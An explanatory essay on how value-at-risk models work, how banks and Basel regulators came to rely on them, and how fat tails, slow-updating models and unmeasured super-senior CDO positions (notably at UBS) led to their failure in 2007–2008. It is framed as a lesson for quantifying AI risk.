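# Fat tails, correlated extremes and the failure of value-at-risk models in 2008, and what it implies for quantifying AI risk

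## What value-at-risk measures and how banks came to rely on it

Value-at-risk (VaR) is an estimate of the loss that a portfolio has only a small, stated probability of exceeding over a stated period. A bank with a one-day 1% VaR of $10 million should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Banks developed the measure in the 1980s to summarize the risk of thousands of trading positions in one figure, and from the late 1990s regulators let them use it to calculate the capital they had to hold against trading losses. In 2007 and 2008, losses at large banks exceeded their VaR far more often than one day in a hundred, and some of the biggest losses came from positions that the banks had treated as almost riskless. The episode is a well-documented case of precise-looking probabilities being badly wrong about rare events. It is relevant to attempts to quantify severe risks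 from artificial intelligence (AI), where there is far less data on past disasters than banks had on prices.

### A quantile of the loss distribution

VaR is a quantile of the portfolio's loss distribution. If L is the loss over the period, with a profit counted as a negative loss, the VaR at confidence level α is the smallest number x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α. When α is 99%, x is the smallest loss that the portfolio has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. Some writers call this a 99% VaR and others a 1% VaR.

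The result depends heavily on the confidence level and the horizon. Linsmeier and Pearson (1996) called VaR numbers meaningless without them in *Risk Measurement*, an early introduction to the subject. If losses follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the 1% VaR is 1.41 times the 5% VaR, and a ten-day VaR is roughly √10, or 3.2, times the one-day figure. Firms' choices varied widely in the mid-1990s, when the bank JP Morgan used 5% and the oil company Mobil used 0.3%. VaR is also not a ceiling on losses, and Linsmeier and Pearson noted that a firm can lose everything.

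An exceedance, which banks and regulators also call an exception, is a day when the actual loss is larger than that day's VaR. An accurate 1% VaR should produce two or three exceedances over 250 trading days, or about a year. Counting them is the basic way to check a VaR model.

### Three ways to compute it

Historical simulation is the method of calculating value-at-risk that needs the least theory. Richard Bookstaber, who had run risk management at Morgan Stanley, Salomon Brothers and two large hedge funds, explained it to a committee of the US Congress (*Testimony of Richard Bookstaber*, 2009). The bank lists everything it holds today, collects the daily returns on each holding over the past 250 trading days, works out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each day, and sorts the 250 results.

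Suppose a bank holds $300 million of shares and $200 million of bonds. On one day last spring, shares fell 1% and bonds rose 0.5%, so today's portfolio would have lost $3 million on the shares and gained $1 million on the bonds, a net loss of $2 million. The bank repeats this calculation for the other 249 days and finds that the three worst losses are $9 million, $6 million and $4 million. One percent of 250 days is two and a half days, so the 1% VaR is the third-worst loss, $4 million, which was exceeded on two days, or 0.8% of the total. (Some banks would interpolate between the second- and third-worst losses.) The estimate depends on only a few days. A quiet year gives a low VaR, and Linsmeier and Pearson pointed out that traders who know the year was quiet can take more risk than the firm's limits intend.

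The variance-covariance method replaces the sorted list with an assumption that the returns are jointly normal. The bank then needs only the standard deviation of each holding and the correlations between them. For two holdings worth X₁ and X₂, the variance of the portfolio is

σ² = X₁²σ₁² + X₂²σ₂² + 2X₁X₂ρσ₁σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the returns and ρ is their correlation. Say that shares have a daily standard deviation of 0.5%, bonds 0.3%, and the correlation is −0.2. The portfolio's standard deviation comes to $1.5 million. A normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time, so the 1% VaR is about $3.5 million. If the correlation went to 1, the same holdings would have a VaR of $4.9 million.

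Monte Carlo simulation also starts from an assumed distribution, but the analyst can choose which one. A computer draws thousands of hypothetical market moves from it and revalues the portfolio for each draw, and the analyst reads the VaR off the sorted results. The method works well for options, whose value does not move in proportion to the underlying price, but its accuracy is limited by how well the chosen distribution describes real market moves.

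These choices change the VaR figure, and so does the software used to calculate it. Linsmeier and Pearson calculated the one-day 5% VaR of a single contract to exchange dollars for pounds, and got $97,230 by historical simulation on 100 days of data and $86,625 by the variance-covariance method. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) describes a 1997 test in which Marshall and Siegel gave eleven software vendors the same portfolios, covariance matrix and method. The standard deviation of the vendors' answers was 1% of the median for currency forwards and 21% for interest rate swaps.

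All three methods rely on past data to estimate possible losses, and all three cover only the positions that someone has entered into the system. Using the normal distribution adds an assumption that practitioners knew to be false. Linsmeier and Pearson wrote in 1996 that actual price changes have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves are more common than under a normal distribution, but they still judged it a reasonable approximation for computing VaR. That judgement was fair for a 5% VaR on an ordinary day, but it gives little assurance about losses far beyond the threshold.

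### What lies beyond the threshold

VaR marks the point where the worst cases begin but does not measure how bad they get. If the loss on the worst day in the example above had been $90 million instead of $9 million, the historical-simulation VaR would still be $4 million.

Expected shortfall is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1% or 2.5%. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) describes VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases and expected shortfall as the expected loss in them. In the example, the worst 1% of 250 days is the two worst days plus half of the third, so expected shortfall is (9 + 6 + 2) / 2.5, or $6.8 million. If the loss on the worst day were $90 million instead of $9 million, expected shortfall would rise to $39.2 million.

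A stranger defect is that VaR can be zero for each of two positions but positive for the two combined. Suppose two bonds each have a 0.7% chance of defaulting and losing 100, and otherwise lose nothing. Since 0.7% is below 1%, each bond has a 99% VaR of zero. If the defaults are independent, the chance that at least one bond defaults is 1 − 0.993², or about 1.4%. That is above 1%, so a portfolio holding both bonds has a 99% VaR of 100.

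An investor who instead bought two units of the same bond would have a VaR of zero, despite a 0.7% chance of losing 200. VaR thus favours the concentrated portfolio over the diversified one. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, traces this to VaR's lack of subadditivity, the property that the risk of a combined portfolio never exceeds the sum of the risks of its parts. Expected shortfall is subadditive. At the 99% level it is 70 for each bond alone, 140 for two units of the same bond, and about 100.5 for the diversified pair.

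How much this matters depends on what a bank holds. If returns are normal, VaR is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation and rewards diversification as it should. It can fail to do so for positions that nearly always pay and occasionally lose a great deal, such as risky bonds or some options. GlobalCapital's *VaR vs. Expected Tail Loss* shows the same problem as with the bonds, at the 95% level, for a trader who has sold two options. A stricter confidence level can help in a given case. At 99.5%, each of the bonds above has a VaR of 100, and so does the pair. But *Subadditivity of value-at-risk for bernoulli random variables* (Hofert and McNeil, 2015) proves that for any confidence level there is a bond portfolio with a VaR above the sum of its parts' VaRs. Anyone who knows the threshold can also look for positions whose losses fall just beyond it.

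### From the 4:15 report to the Basel rules

By the 1980s, large banks traded currencies, bonds, oil and options on all of them, and each desk measured its exposure in its own units. Banks could not add an oil desk's sensitivity to a yen desk's, so they wanted one number that would measure risk across all their desks.

*Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by the Bank of England's head of financial stability, dates the rise of VaR from the stock market crash of October 1987. According to Haldane, by 1989 JP Morgan's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, had called for a "4:15 report" showing how much the bank could lose if the next day were fairly bad. Holton describes how trading units e-mailed their sensitivities to several hundred market prices and rates each day, and the bank combined them with a covariance matrix to calculate a one-day 95% VaR, assuming normality. From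 1990 these figures went into a report for the 4:15 pm treasury meeting and on to Weatherstone.

In July 1993 the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers, regulators and academics, recommended that derivatives dealers measure their market risk with VaR and stress tests. In October 1994 JP Morgan released its method for free under the name RiskMetrics, with a technical document and a set of volatilities and correlations. Holton credits RiskMetrics with making VaR widely known, but considers it no technical advance on what other banks already did. MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001) describes it as the industry benchmark. In a 1994 survey that Linsmeier and Pearson cite, 43% of derivatives dealers used some form of VaR and another 37% planned to by the end of 1995.

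Regulators adopted VaR after the banks did. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision (now spelled Basel), where central banks and supervisors from the main industrial countries agree on capital rules, had proposed its own crude formula for market risk in 1993. Banks objected that their internal models were better, and the Committee gave way. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) let a bank use its own model if it computed VaR daily at the 99% level, for a ten-day horizon, from at least one year of data. Capital had to equal the previous day's VaR or three times the average of the last sixty days, whichever was higher. A bank with a steady one-day VaR of $10 million could multiply it by √10 to get a ten-day VaR of about $32 million, and would then need about $95 million of capital.

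Many banks thought the multiplier of three was too high. The Committee defended it on the grounds that markets have fat tails, volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. It had therefore identified the weaknesses by January 1996, but it had no way to measure them and covered them all with one round number. The Committee also loosened its 1995 proposal in a way that would matter later. The proposal had required banks to add up their VaR for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities, as if large losses in all four could happen at once. The final rules let banks offset one against another using past correlations, provided that the supervisor was satisfied with how the bank measured those correlations.

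In its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), the Basle Committee told supervisors to check banks' models by counting the days, out of the latest 250, on which losses exceeded the one-day 99% VaR. Supervisors were to raise the multiplier for banks with too many such days. The last three columns of the table below follow from the Committee's probabilities.

| Exceedances in 250 days | Zone | Added to the multiplier | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if it is 2% | Chance if it is 3% |
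|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 0 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 0.40–0.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 1.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A year of data is often too little to tell a good model from a bad one. A bank whose exceedances occurred at three times the proper rate would land in the red zone in fewer than one year in four, and would look sound in one year in eight. The Committee knew this and used the yellow zone to shift the burden of proof onto the bank. The Committee's probabilities also assume that exceedances on different days are independent, although it recognised that a sudden shift in markets could cause a run of them.

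The rules took effect around the start of 1998 and remained the basis of market-risk capital until the crisis, after which regulators moved in stages to expected shortfall (Chen 2014, *Measuring market risk under the Basel accords*).

### Securitisation and the slices banks kept

Some of the worst losses came from mortgage securities whose design made them look nearly risk-free. In a securitisation, a bank pools loans and transfers them to a separate legal entity, which issues securities and pays investors from the borrowers' repayments. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is one such security, backed by a pool of loans, bonds or other debt. Its designers usually divide it into slices, called tranches, that absorb losses in a fixed order (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010, *The Devil is in the Tails*).

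A typical split is 80% senior, 15% mezzanine and 5% equity. In a $1 billion pool, the equity tranche is then $50 million, the mezzanine $150 million and the senior $800 million. If the pool loses $120 million, the equity holders lose everything, the mezzanine holders lose $70 million and the senior holders lose nothing. The senior tranche loses money only after the pool has lost a fifth of its value. That cushion let a pool of middling loans support a large tranche with the top credit rating, AAA. The designers made the senior tranche as big as the rating would allow, which often left it just inside the AAA boundary. Dealers also split a super-senior tranche off the top, which bears losses only after they have wiped out every other tranche.

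The safety of such a slice depends almost entirely on whether the loans default together. Suppose there are 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of defaulting and paying nothing back. If the defaults are independent, the chance that more than 20 loans default is about one in fifty million. If the loans either all default or are all repaid, that chance is 5%, even though each loan is no riskier than before.

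A super-senior tranche is thus an extreme version of the bonds in the earlier example, with a small chance of loss on a very large sum. If a holder estimates that chance at below 1%, its 99% VaR from default risk is zero. A trading-book VaR also tracks daily price changes, but the price of a AAA tranche barely moved in calm years, so those changes gave little warning either. Bookstaber testified that some banks left CDOs out of the VaR calculation entirely, partly because the AAA rating made the omission seem harmless. Capital charges for many of the most complex securities were based on their credit ratings and turned out to be far too low. Donnelly and Embrechts say one major cause of the crisis was that large institutions went from keeping the risky equity tranche to stockpiling the senior one.

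*The Turner Review* (2009) of the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, describes how low interest rates led investors to seek slightly higher yields and contributed to a boom in mortgage lending, as lending standards fell and house prices rose. In February 2007 defaults on subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit, began to rise noticeably. By August the strain had spread to markets well beyond housing. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the insurer American International Group nearly collapsed. By February 2009, on Haldane's figures, bank shares had lost almost 60% of their value.

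## How bank risk estimates compared with losses in 2007 and 2008

The claim that banks' VaR models failed in the crisis can mean three things. It can mean that the stated probability was wrong, so that losses exceeded a 1% VaR on far more than 1% of days. It can also mean that the most dangerous positions were left out of the calculation or assigned almost no risk, or that banks and regulators used VaR for purposes it could not serve, such as estimating how much capital a bank needs to survive a bad year. The distinction matters because a better statistical model can correct a wrong probability but cannot account for a position that nobody has entered. All three failures occurred in 2007 and 2008, but they account for very different amounts of the loss.

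### How to test a stated probability

A VaR model makes a forecast every day, so its owner can check it. The first check is coverage, which means whether losses exceed VaR as often as they should. The Basel zones described earlier are a rough test of it. Statisticians use a sharper one, which compares how likely the observed record would be if the true exceedance rate were 1% with how likely it would be if the true rate were the one observed. With n₁ exceedances, n₀ other days and an observed rate q̂ = n₁/(n₀ + n₁), the test statistic is

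LR = −2 log [ 0.01^n₁ × 0.99^n₀ / ( q̂^n₁ × (1 − q̂)^n₀ ) ]

If the model is accurate, this figure exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Ten exceedances in 250 days give 13.0, so the model almost certainly understates risk. Six give 3.6, which is slightly too low to reject the model. A year with no exceedances gives 5.0, so a statistician would also reject that model, for overstating risk.

A model can pass this test and still be useless when it matters. Suppose a bank has ten exceedances in 1,000 days, exactly the right number, but they fall on ten consecutive days. Each of the first nine was followed by another the next day, when the chance of that should have been 1%. The second check is therefore for clustering. One version estimates the probability of an exceedance on the day after an exceedance and on the day after a quiet day, and tests whether the two differ by more than chance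 would explain. It only detects clusters on consecutive days. Another version uses the waiting times between exceedances. If exceedances are independent, the chance of one tomorrow doesn't depend on how long ago the last one occurred, so a mixture of very short and very long gaps is evidence against independence.

### Five large US banks, before and during the crisis

The best evidence on the first claim comes from O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), two US Federal Reserve economists with access to confidential data. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before*, they compared the daily 1% VaR of five large US banks with the banks' daily trading revenue. The records begin in the early 2000s for four of the banks and in 2005 for the other, and the crisis period starts in June 2007. The banks are anonymous, and the economists rescaled the figures to prevent identification.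 Three of the banks used standard historical simulation, a fourth scaled it to recent volatility, and the fifth simulated from an assumed distribution. On average, the banks used about three years of market data and updated it with a lag of about a month.

Over the whole period, four of the five banks had exceedance rates that did not differ significantly from 1%, so most of the models were adequate on coverage alone. But every bank failed the test for clustering, because almost all of the exceedances came after June 2007. Four years with no exceedances followed by one year at 5% average out at 1%. The banks' risk estimates were therefore about right as a long-run average but wrong nearly all of the time, because they were too high before the crisis and too low once it began.

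Before the crisis, the banks' VaR estimates were too high. Two banks had no exceedances in the main pre-crisis sample, and average VaR at the four banks with long records was between 1.8 and 3.5 times the loss they exceeded on 1% of days. Part of the gap arose because reported trading revenue included fees, commissions and interest, which are nearly always positive, while VaR covered only changes in the value of positions. A loss on positions therefore counted as an exceedance only if it was still larger than VaR after that income was added. Reported revenue included the same income during the crisis, so the crisis figures, bad as they are, make the models look more accurate than they were.

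From June 2007, losses exceeded VaR on between 2.7% and 4% of days at three banks, 5.1% at another and 10% at the worst, which the study calls bank 2. Bank 2's average VaR was only 8% of the loss that it exceeded on 1% of days. Its worst single loss exceeded that day's VaR by 38 times the bank's average VaR. Within the crisis period, the tests found clear clustering of exceedances at three of the banks but none at bank 2, probably because its exceedances were frequent throughout.

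The immediate cause of the mismatch was that the banks' VaR adjusted slowly. At four of the five banks, more than 95% of the crisis-period variation in the size of daily gains and losses occurred in swings lasting less than three months, but only 10% to 22% of the variation in VaR did. Trading results became highly volatile in the summer of 2007, while the banks' average VaR rose gradually until late 2008. Because all five banks' VaRs rose gradually together, they became highly correlated. O'Brien and Szerszen distinguish this from a simultaneous jump, and they doubt that such slow movement could have produced the strong feedback through forced selling that some theorists describe.

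Earlier research had given reason to expect this. *How accurate are value-at-risk models at commercial banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2002) studied six large US banks between 1998 and 2000. It also found that VaRs were too high in ordinary times, and that exceedances bunched together after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. A longer version of the later study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk before, during and after* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), adds that the banks' VaRs were again too high after the 2007–2008 crisis.

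### What a faster model would have changed

If slowness was the trouble, a model that reacts daily should have done better. The usual choice is GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), which treats volatility as something that changes from day to day and re-estimates it after each new result. In its simplest form,

σₜ² = b₀ + b₁σₜ₋₁² + b₂εₜ₋₁²

where σₜ² is the variance forecast for day t, and εₜ₋₁ is the amount by which the previous day's result differed from what the model expected. The b's are constants estimated from past data.

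A bank with an estimated daily volatility of $1 million has a 1% VaR of $2.33 million under a normal distribution. If it then loses $5 million in a day, the new variance, with b₀ = 0.01, b₁ = 0.90, b₂ = 0.09 and money in millions of dollars, is 0.01 + 0.90 + 0.09 × 25 = 3.16. Volatility rises to $1.78 million and VaR to $4.14 million by the next morning. If the bank has no gain or loss the following day, VaR falls to $3.94 million, and it keeps falling until the next shock. Under historical simulation with 500 days of data, the same loss would push the list of worst days down by only one place, moving VaR from the old sixth-worst loss to the old fifth-worst.

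O'Brien and Szerszen fitted both kinds of model to each bank's daily revenue, using a rolling two-year window and forecasting one day ahead. The table gives the share of days on which losses exceeded each 1% VaR. The GARCH columns are for models with normally distributed shocks.

| Bank | Own VaR, before June 2007 | Own VaR, crisis | Historical simulation, crisis | GARCH, before June 2007 | GARCH, crisis |
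|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0% | 2.7% | 5.1% | – | 3.1% |

A simple GARCH model, which used no information about the banks' holdings, outperformed the internal models of four of the five banks. The improvement was large at banks 2 and 4, and only bank 4's GARCH exceedances still showed clustering. Berkowitz and O'Brien had already found in 2002 that a simple GARCH model was at least as accurate as the banks' own models, so this result is not just hindsight. But GARCH still missed its target by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in the crisis, so better statistics would have corrected much of the banks' error but not all of it.

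The faster model, GARCH, also had weaknesses. After a very large loss, it raised VaR more than later results justified. At the three banks with the milder problems, the bank's own VaR still helped predict whether the next day would be turbulent. At two of them it did so better than GARCH, presumably because the bank knew its current positions. A risk manager also cannot use GARCH fitted to total revenue to identify which desk should take less risk.

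Giving the GARCH model fatter tails lowered the crisis exceedance rates of banks 1, 3 and 5 to between 1.7% and 2.9%, but the plain normal version did better at banks 2 and 4, which had the most extreme losses. One of the fat-tailed versions in effect treated huge losses as occasional events to be expected from a fat-tailed distribution, so it did not raise its volatility forecast by much. The economists' estimates of expected shortfall were reasonable before the crisis, but on crisis days when losses exceeded the model's VaR, the average loss was between 20% and 83% larger than the expected shortfall forecast for those days.

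### The exceedances that banks disclosed

Some banks published exceedance counts under their own names, but these are easy to misread because investment banks usually reported a 95% VaR and commercial banks a 99% VaR. Over a quarter of about 63 trading days, an accurate 95% VaR should produce about three exceedances on average, and an accurate 99% VaR fewer than one. The third-quarter figures below come from the trade-press report *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* and from Jorion's *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (2009), which also gives the annual totals.

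| Bank | VaR level | Expected in a quarter | Third quarter of 2007 | Expected in a year | All of 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3 | 13 | – |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 3 | 5 | 13 | 10 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 3 | 10 | 13 | 27 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 0.6 | 5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 0.6 | 7 | 2.5 | 9 |
| UBS | 99% | 0.6 | 16 | 2.5 | 29 |

Lehman's three exceedances were the number expected from a sound model, although the press presented all of these counts as signs of trouble. Goldman's five would occur by chance in about one quarter in five, and its total for the year was below the expected number. If the model was right and the days were independent, the probability of Bear Stearns's ten was about one in a thousand. JPMorgan's five were less likely still, and UBS's sixteen, its first since 1998, were practically impossible.

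Jorion, a finance professor who wrote a standard textbook on VaR, argues from the spread between banks that risk systems did not all perform badly. That is fair for 2007, and the spread persisted in 2008, when UBS had 50 exceedances at the 99% level and Bank of America had two, according to *VaR Is From Mars, Capital Is From Venus* (Finger, 2009). But a low count is weak evidence that a bank is safe, since Lehman had the fewest exceedances in the table for the third quarter of 2007 and was bankrupt a year later.

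### UBS and the positions that VaR did not register

UBS is the clearest case of the second failure, in which the risk measure did not capture the danger. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), an investigation by UBS's home supervisor, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, put the bank's write-downs for 2007 and the first half of 2008 at about $42.8 billion. About $21.7 billion of that came from super-senior tranches of CDOs, of which UBS held about $50 billion just before the crisis.

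UBS's CDO desk packaged mortgage securities into CDOs and sold the riskier tranches. It kept the super-senior tranches, which paid so little interest that outside investors did not much want them. It also bought super-senior tranches from other firms. Felix Salmon's *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* quotes the bank's report to shareholders, according to which these purchases made up $20.8 billion of its $50 billion in super-senior holdings. UBS had a very high credit rating and lent to its own desks on generous terms, so even a low-yielding security earned slightly more than the desk paid to borrow. Because the margin was so small, the trade was worth doing only on a very large scale. At an illustrative margin of 0.2 percentage points, $50 billion would bring in $100 million a year.

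It also had to look nearly free of risk, and several practices combined to make it look that way:

- **The rating.** The tranches were rated AAA, and UBS modelled them using the yields of AAA corporate bonds. The two behave quite differently. A corporate bond usually weakens by degrees, while a super-senior tranche can be untouched for years and then lose value fast as the tranches below it are used up.
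- **The hedges.** On the largest group of super-seniors, UBS bought protection that typically covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. The desk chose that level from a statistical analysis of past price movements and then treated the positions as fully hedged. On a $1 billion position, 4% protection pays for the first $40 million. If the position loses $400 million, the bank bears the other $360 million.
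- **The insurers.** UBS hedged other positions with specialist bond insurers, and did not allow for the fact that those insurers would be more likely to fail if the CDOs they had insured lost value.
- **Net reporting.** Senior managers saw positions after hedges. A tranche that the desk counted as hedged disappeared from the figures, including one with 2% protection.

UBS staff therefore regarded the super-seniors as "VaR neutral", meaning that holding more of them did not raise the bank's VaR. The super-seniors did not appear in the main internal risk reports and needed little regulatory capital, and most business lines had no limit on the face value they could hold. The bank kept adding to them in the second quarter of 2007, and the managers responsible considered asking for higher risk limits.

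Stress tests should have been the safeguard, since they estimate losses in a specified disaster, however unlikely. UBS's top executives used them as their main risk tool. But the scenarios were based on historical statistics, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that staff had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The trade-press report *UBS report lists failures in risk management* notes that both the VaR and the stress tests relied on five years of mostly benign data.

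UBS's research analysts wrote about the worsening subprime market in early 2007, though they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. Internal auditors told a risk committee that a AAA-rated CDO tranche could erode suddenly. The committee asked for a closer look at the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. The Commission concluded that managers had trusted the bank's risk controls, and it found no evidence that they had knowingly hidden the risk or increased it for the sake of bonuses.

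A backtest could not have exposed any of this in advance, because counting exceedances only checks a model against past losses, and these positions had not yet had any. Until the summer of 2007, UBS had gone almost nine years without an exceedance, and the prices of its super-seniors had hardly moved.

### The dispute over what VaR was for

In March 2009 the FSA published a list of VaR's deficiencies. It said that models based on a short window, such as the past twelve months, showed low risk in calm markets and so encouraged banks to take more risk. It also criticised the assumptions that returns follow a normal distribution and that a bank's own trades do not affect the market or coincide with those of other banks. Most fundamentally, it questioned whether past prices can yield probabilities for future ones, since markets may be subject to uncertainty that nobody can quantify.

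Finger, who worked for the risk-software firm RiskMetrics and so had an interest in the matter, replied a month later that the regulator had described the problem correctly but misidentified its cause. UBS gave equal weight to five years of data rather than using a short window, and warned in its annual report that this made its VaR slow to respond. It had one of the worst records in the industry, while Bank of America, which had moved to more frequent updates, had one of the best. Finger also argued that models with fat tails but no volatility updating do worse than models that assume a normal distribution but update their volatility estimates. He wrote that forecasting volatility has to come first, just as anyone guessing the heights of schoolchildren should first ask their ages.

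The Federal Reserve economists' results mostly support him. Three of their five banks used plain historical simulation, which does not assume a normal distribution, and the reactive normal model did better than the bank's own model at all but one bank. His other main point was that the worst errors came from missing or badly chosen risk factors, which fits UBS closely. He proposed testing how a model represents each instrument by comparing the price changes it implies with actual market prices. He also proposed excluding any instrument without such prices from model-based capital rules, which would probably have excluded UBS's super-seniors.

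Jorion defended VaR differently, arguing that a large loss does not show that a risk model was wrong, because VaR is not a ceiling on losses. US shares fell 38% in 2008, so a portfolio with half the market's sensitivity should have lost about 19%. The fall was severe but not unprecedented, since shares had fallen 43% in 1931. This argument answers the cruder criticisms of VaR, but it does not defend the model at UBS, whose 29 exceedances in 2007 Jorion himself regards as conclusive evidence of a flawed system.

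The regulator's case is much stronger on capital. FSA figures for four banks in 2007 show capital requirements for market risk of 0.1% to 1.1% of trading assets, which made up 27% to 57% of the banks' total assets. A fall of about 1% in the value of those trading assets would have used up the requirement at any of the four. Finger largely conceded this point. He argued that a short-term forecast should rise and fall with the market but a capital requirement should not, and that ten days is far too short a horizon for setting bank capital. Regulators had tried to use one number for both purposes and, in his view, had achieved neither. He also agreed that VaR models of the time could not detect systemic risk.

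Jorion's example of misuse is economic capital, a bank's internal estimate of the capital it needs to cover all its risks over a year. Deutsche Bank reported €13,611 million for the end of 2007 at a 99.98% confidence level, which means its losses should exceed that amount in only one year out of 5,000. No bank has enough data to support such a claim, and Jorion thought the true margin of error was several billion euros at best. American International Group maintained until 2007 that it had $15 billion more capital than its economic capital model required, but it later needed a government rescue of about $170 billion.

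### How much of the loss a daily VaR could have caught

No one has published a full accounting of how much of the banks' losses VaR could have captured, but the UBS figures give a rough idea. About half of the write-downs came from positions that the bank treated as VaR neutral, so its VaR did not reflect their risk. The rest came from a mixture of holdings, including those of an in-house hedge fund and asset-backed securities that the treasury desk held as a liquidity reserve. VaR could have captured some of the risk in these holdings, to the extent that their prices moved.

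In the first quarter of 2008 UBS removed its US mortgage positions from its VaR calculation on the grounds that VaR was not an adequate measure for assets it could not easily sell. Its ten-day 99% VaR then fell from SFr665 million to SFr306 million, according to the news report *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*. The higher figure corresponds to a one-day VaR of about SFr210 million, or roughly $200 million at the exchange rates of the time. UBS's write-downs over the 250 or so trading days to the end of June 2008 were $42.8 billion, about 200 times as much, but spread evenly they come to about $171 million a day. In principle a bank could lose that much every day for a year without a single exceedance. UBS's losses were uneven and produced many exceedances, but the calculation shows why a daily threshold is a poor guide to a loss that builds up over months in positions the bank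 cannot sell.

Banks could use VaR to spot trouble in positions with live prices. Jorion, citing Joe Nocera's reporting in the New York Times, says that Goldman Sachs noticed in December 2006 that losses on its mortgage desk had exceeded VaR for several consecutive days. The firm investigated and cut its exposure months before the crisis, but UBS had no such signal from its super-senior tranches.

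## Fat tails: why extreme losses were more likely than the models said

Goldman Sachs's flagship hedge fund, GEO, lost 27% of its value between January and August 2007. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the Financial Times that Goldman had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". He was explaining the fund's losses, not days when the bank's losses exceeded its own VaR.

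*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how often large daily losses should occur if returns follow a normal distribution. A loss of three standard deviations should occur about once in three years, one of four once in 126 years, and one of five about once in 14,000 years. A loss of 25 standard deviations should occur once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. Commentators had been quoting once in 100,000 years for a loss that large, which is about right for 5.4 standard deviations. Haldane pointed out that even a loss of 7.26 standard deviations should occur only about once in the age of the universe.

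Haldane's explanation, that the model was wrong, is hard to dispute. But a model can be wrong about a distribution's width or about its shape, which includes how fat the tails are, and Viniar's remark does not show which was wrong here.

### What makes a tail fat

A loss distribution has a fat tail if, far enough out, multiplying the loss by a given factor always divides its probability by the same amount. Danielsson and Zhou (2015), in *Why risk is so hard to measure*, use the standard definition, which is that for some positive number α and every x > 0,

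P(L > tx) / P(L > t) → x^(−α) as t → ∞

The number α is the tail index, and a tail of this kind is called a power law. With an index of 3, a loss twice as large is eight times rarer, whether the loss doubles from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Under a normal distribution, each doubling reduces the probability by a larger factor than the one before. Going from two standard deviations to four makes a loss about 700 times rarer, and going from four to eight makes it about 50 billion times rarer.

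Let L be a bank's 1% VaR, the loss it exceeds on one day in 100. If the tail is a power law with an index of 3 beyond L, the chance of losing more than 5L in a day is 0.01 / 5³, or 0.00008, which is one day in 12,500, or once in 50 years. Under a normal distribution, L is 2.33 standard deviations and 5L is 11.6, so a loss that large would occur about once in 10²⁸ years. The table gives the average wait for other multiples of L, assuming 250 trading days a year.

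| Daily loss above | Tail index 2 | Tail index 3 | Tail index 4 | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2L | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 6.4 years | 2,400 years |
| 3L | 3.6 years | 11 years | 32 years | 2.7 billion years |
| 5L | 10 years | 50 years | 250 years | 3 × 10²⁸ years |
| 10L | 40 years | 400 years | 4,000 years | 8 × 10¹¹⁶ years |

All four distributions have the same 1% VaR, so a bank that only counts how often losses exceed VaR cannot tell them apart. Danielsson and Zhou analysed 7,686 US stocks between 1926 and 2014 and estimated the tail index at around 4.

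A distribution can have a large variance without having a fat tail. Doubling the standard deviation of a normal distribution doubles the loss at each probability level in the tail, but a loss five times as large as an already rare one is still extremely unlikely. Skew is also distinct from tail fatness. The exponential distribution is skewed but has a thin tail, and Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has fat tails, with a tail index of 3, even though it is symmetrical.

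Changing volatility can be mistaken for a fat tail. Suppose returns are normal every day, but the standard deviation is 1 on 95% of days and 5 on the other 5%. An analyst who pools all the days will find a standard deviation of 1.48. Losses of more than five times that will occur about once in 290 days, whereas a normal distribution with the same standard deviation would predict one in 14,000 years. The pooled data look fat-tailed, but the normal distribution would be enough for someone who knew each morning which kind of day it was. A good volatility forecast would not solve the problem if the daily shocks themselves followed a power law, because a huge loss could then occur even on a day correctly forecast to have low volatility.

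Viniar said that 25-standard-deviation losses had happened several days in a row. If daily returns follow Student's t with an index of 3, such a loss has a probability of about 1 in 74,000 on any given day and should occur about once in 300 years. Dowd and colleagues called the fat-tails defence irrelevant because even a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁶ would be negligible, but that number is far too small. Fat tails still don't explain the run of losses, since two such days in a row, if independent, should occur about once in 20 million years. An out-of-date standard deviation explains the run more easily. If the true standard deviation had risen to ten times the estimate, these were 2.5-standard-deviation losses, which occur about once in 160 days under a normal distribution even when volatility is constant.

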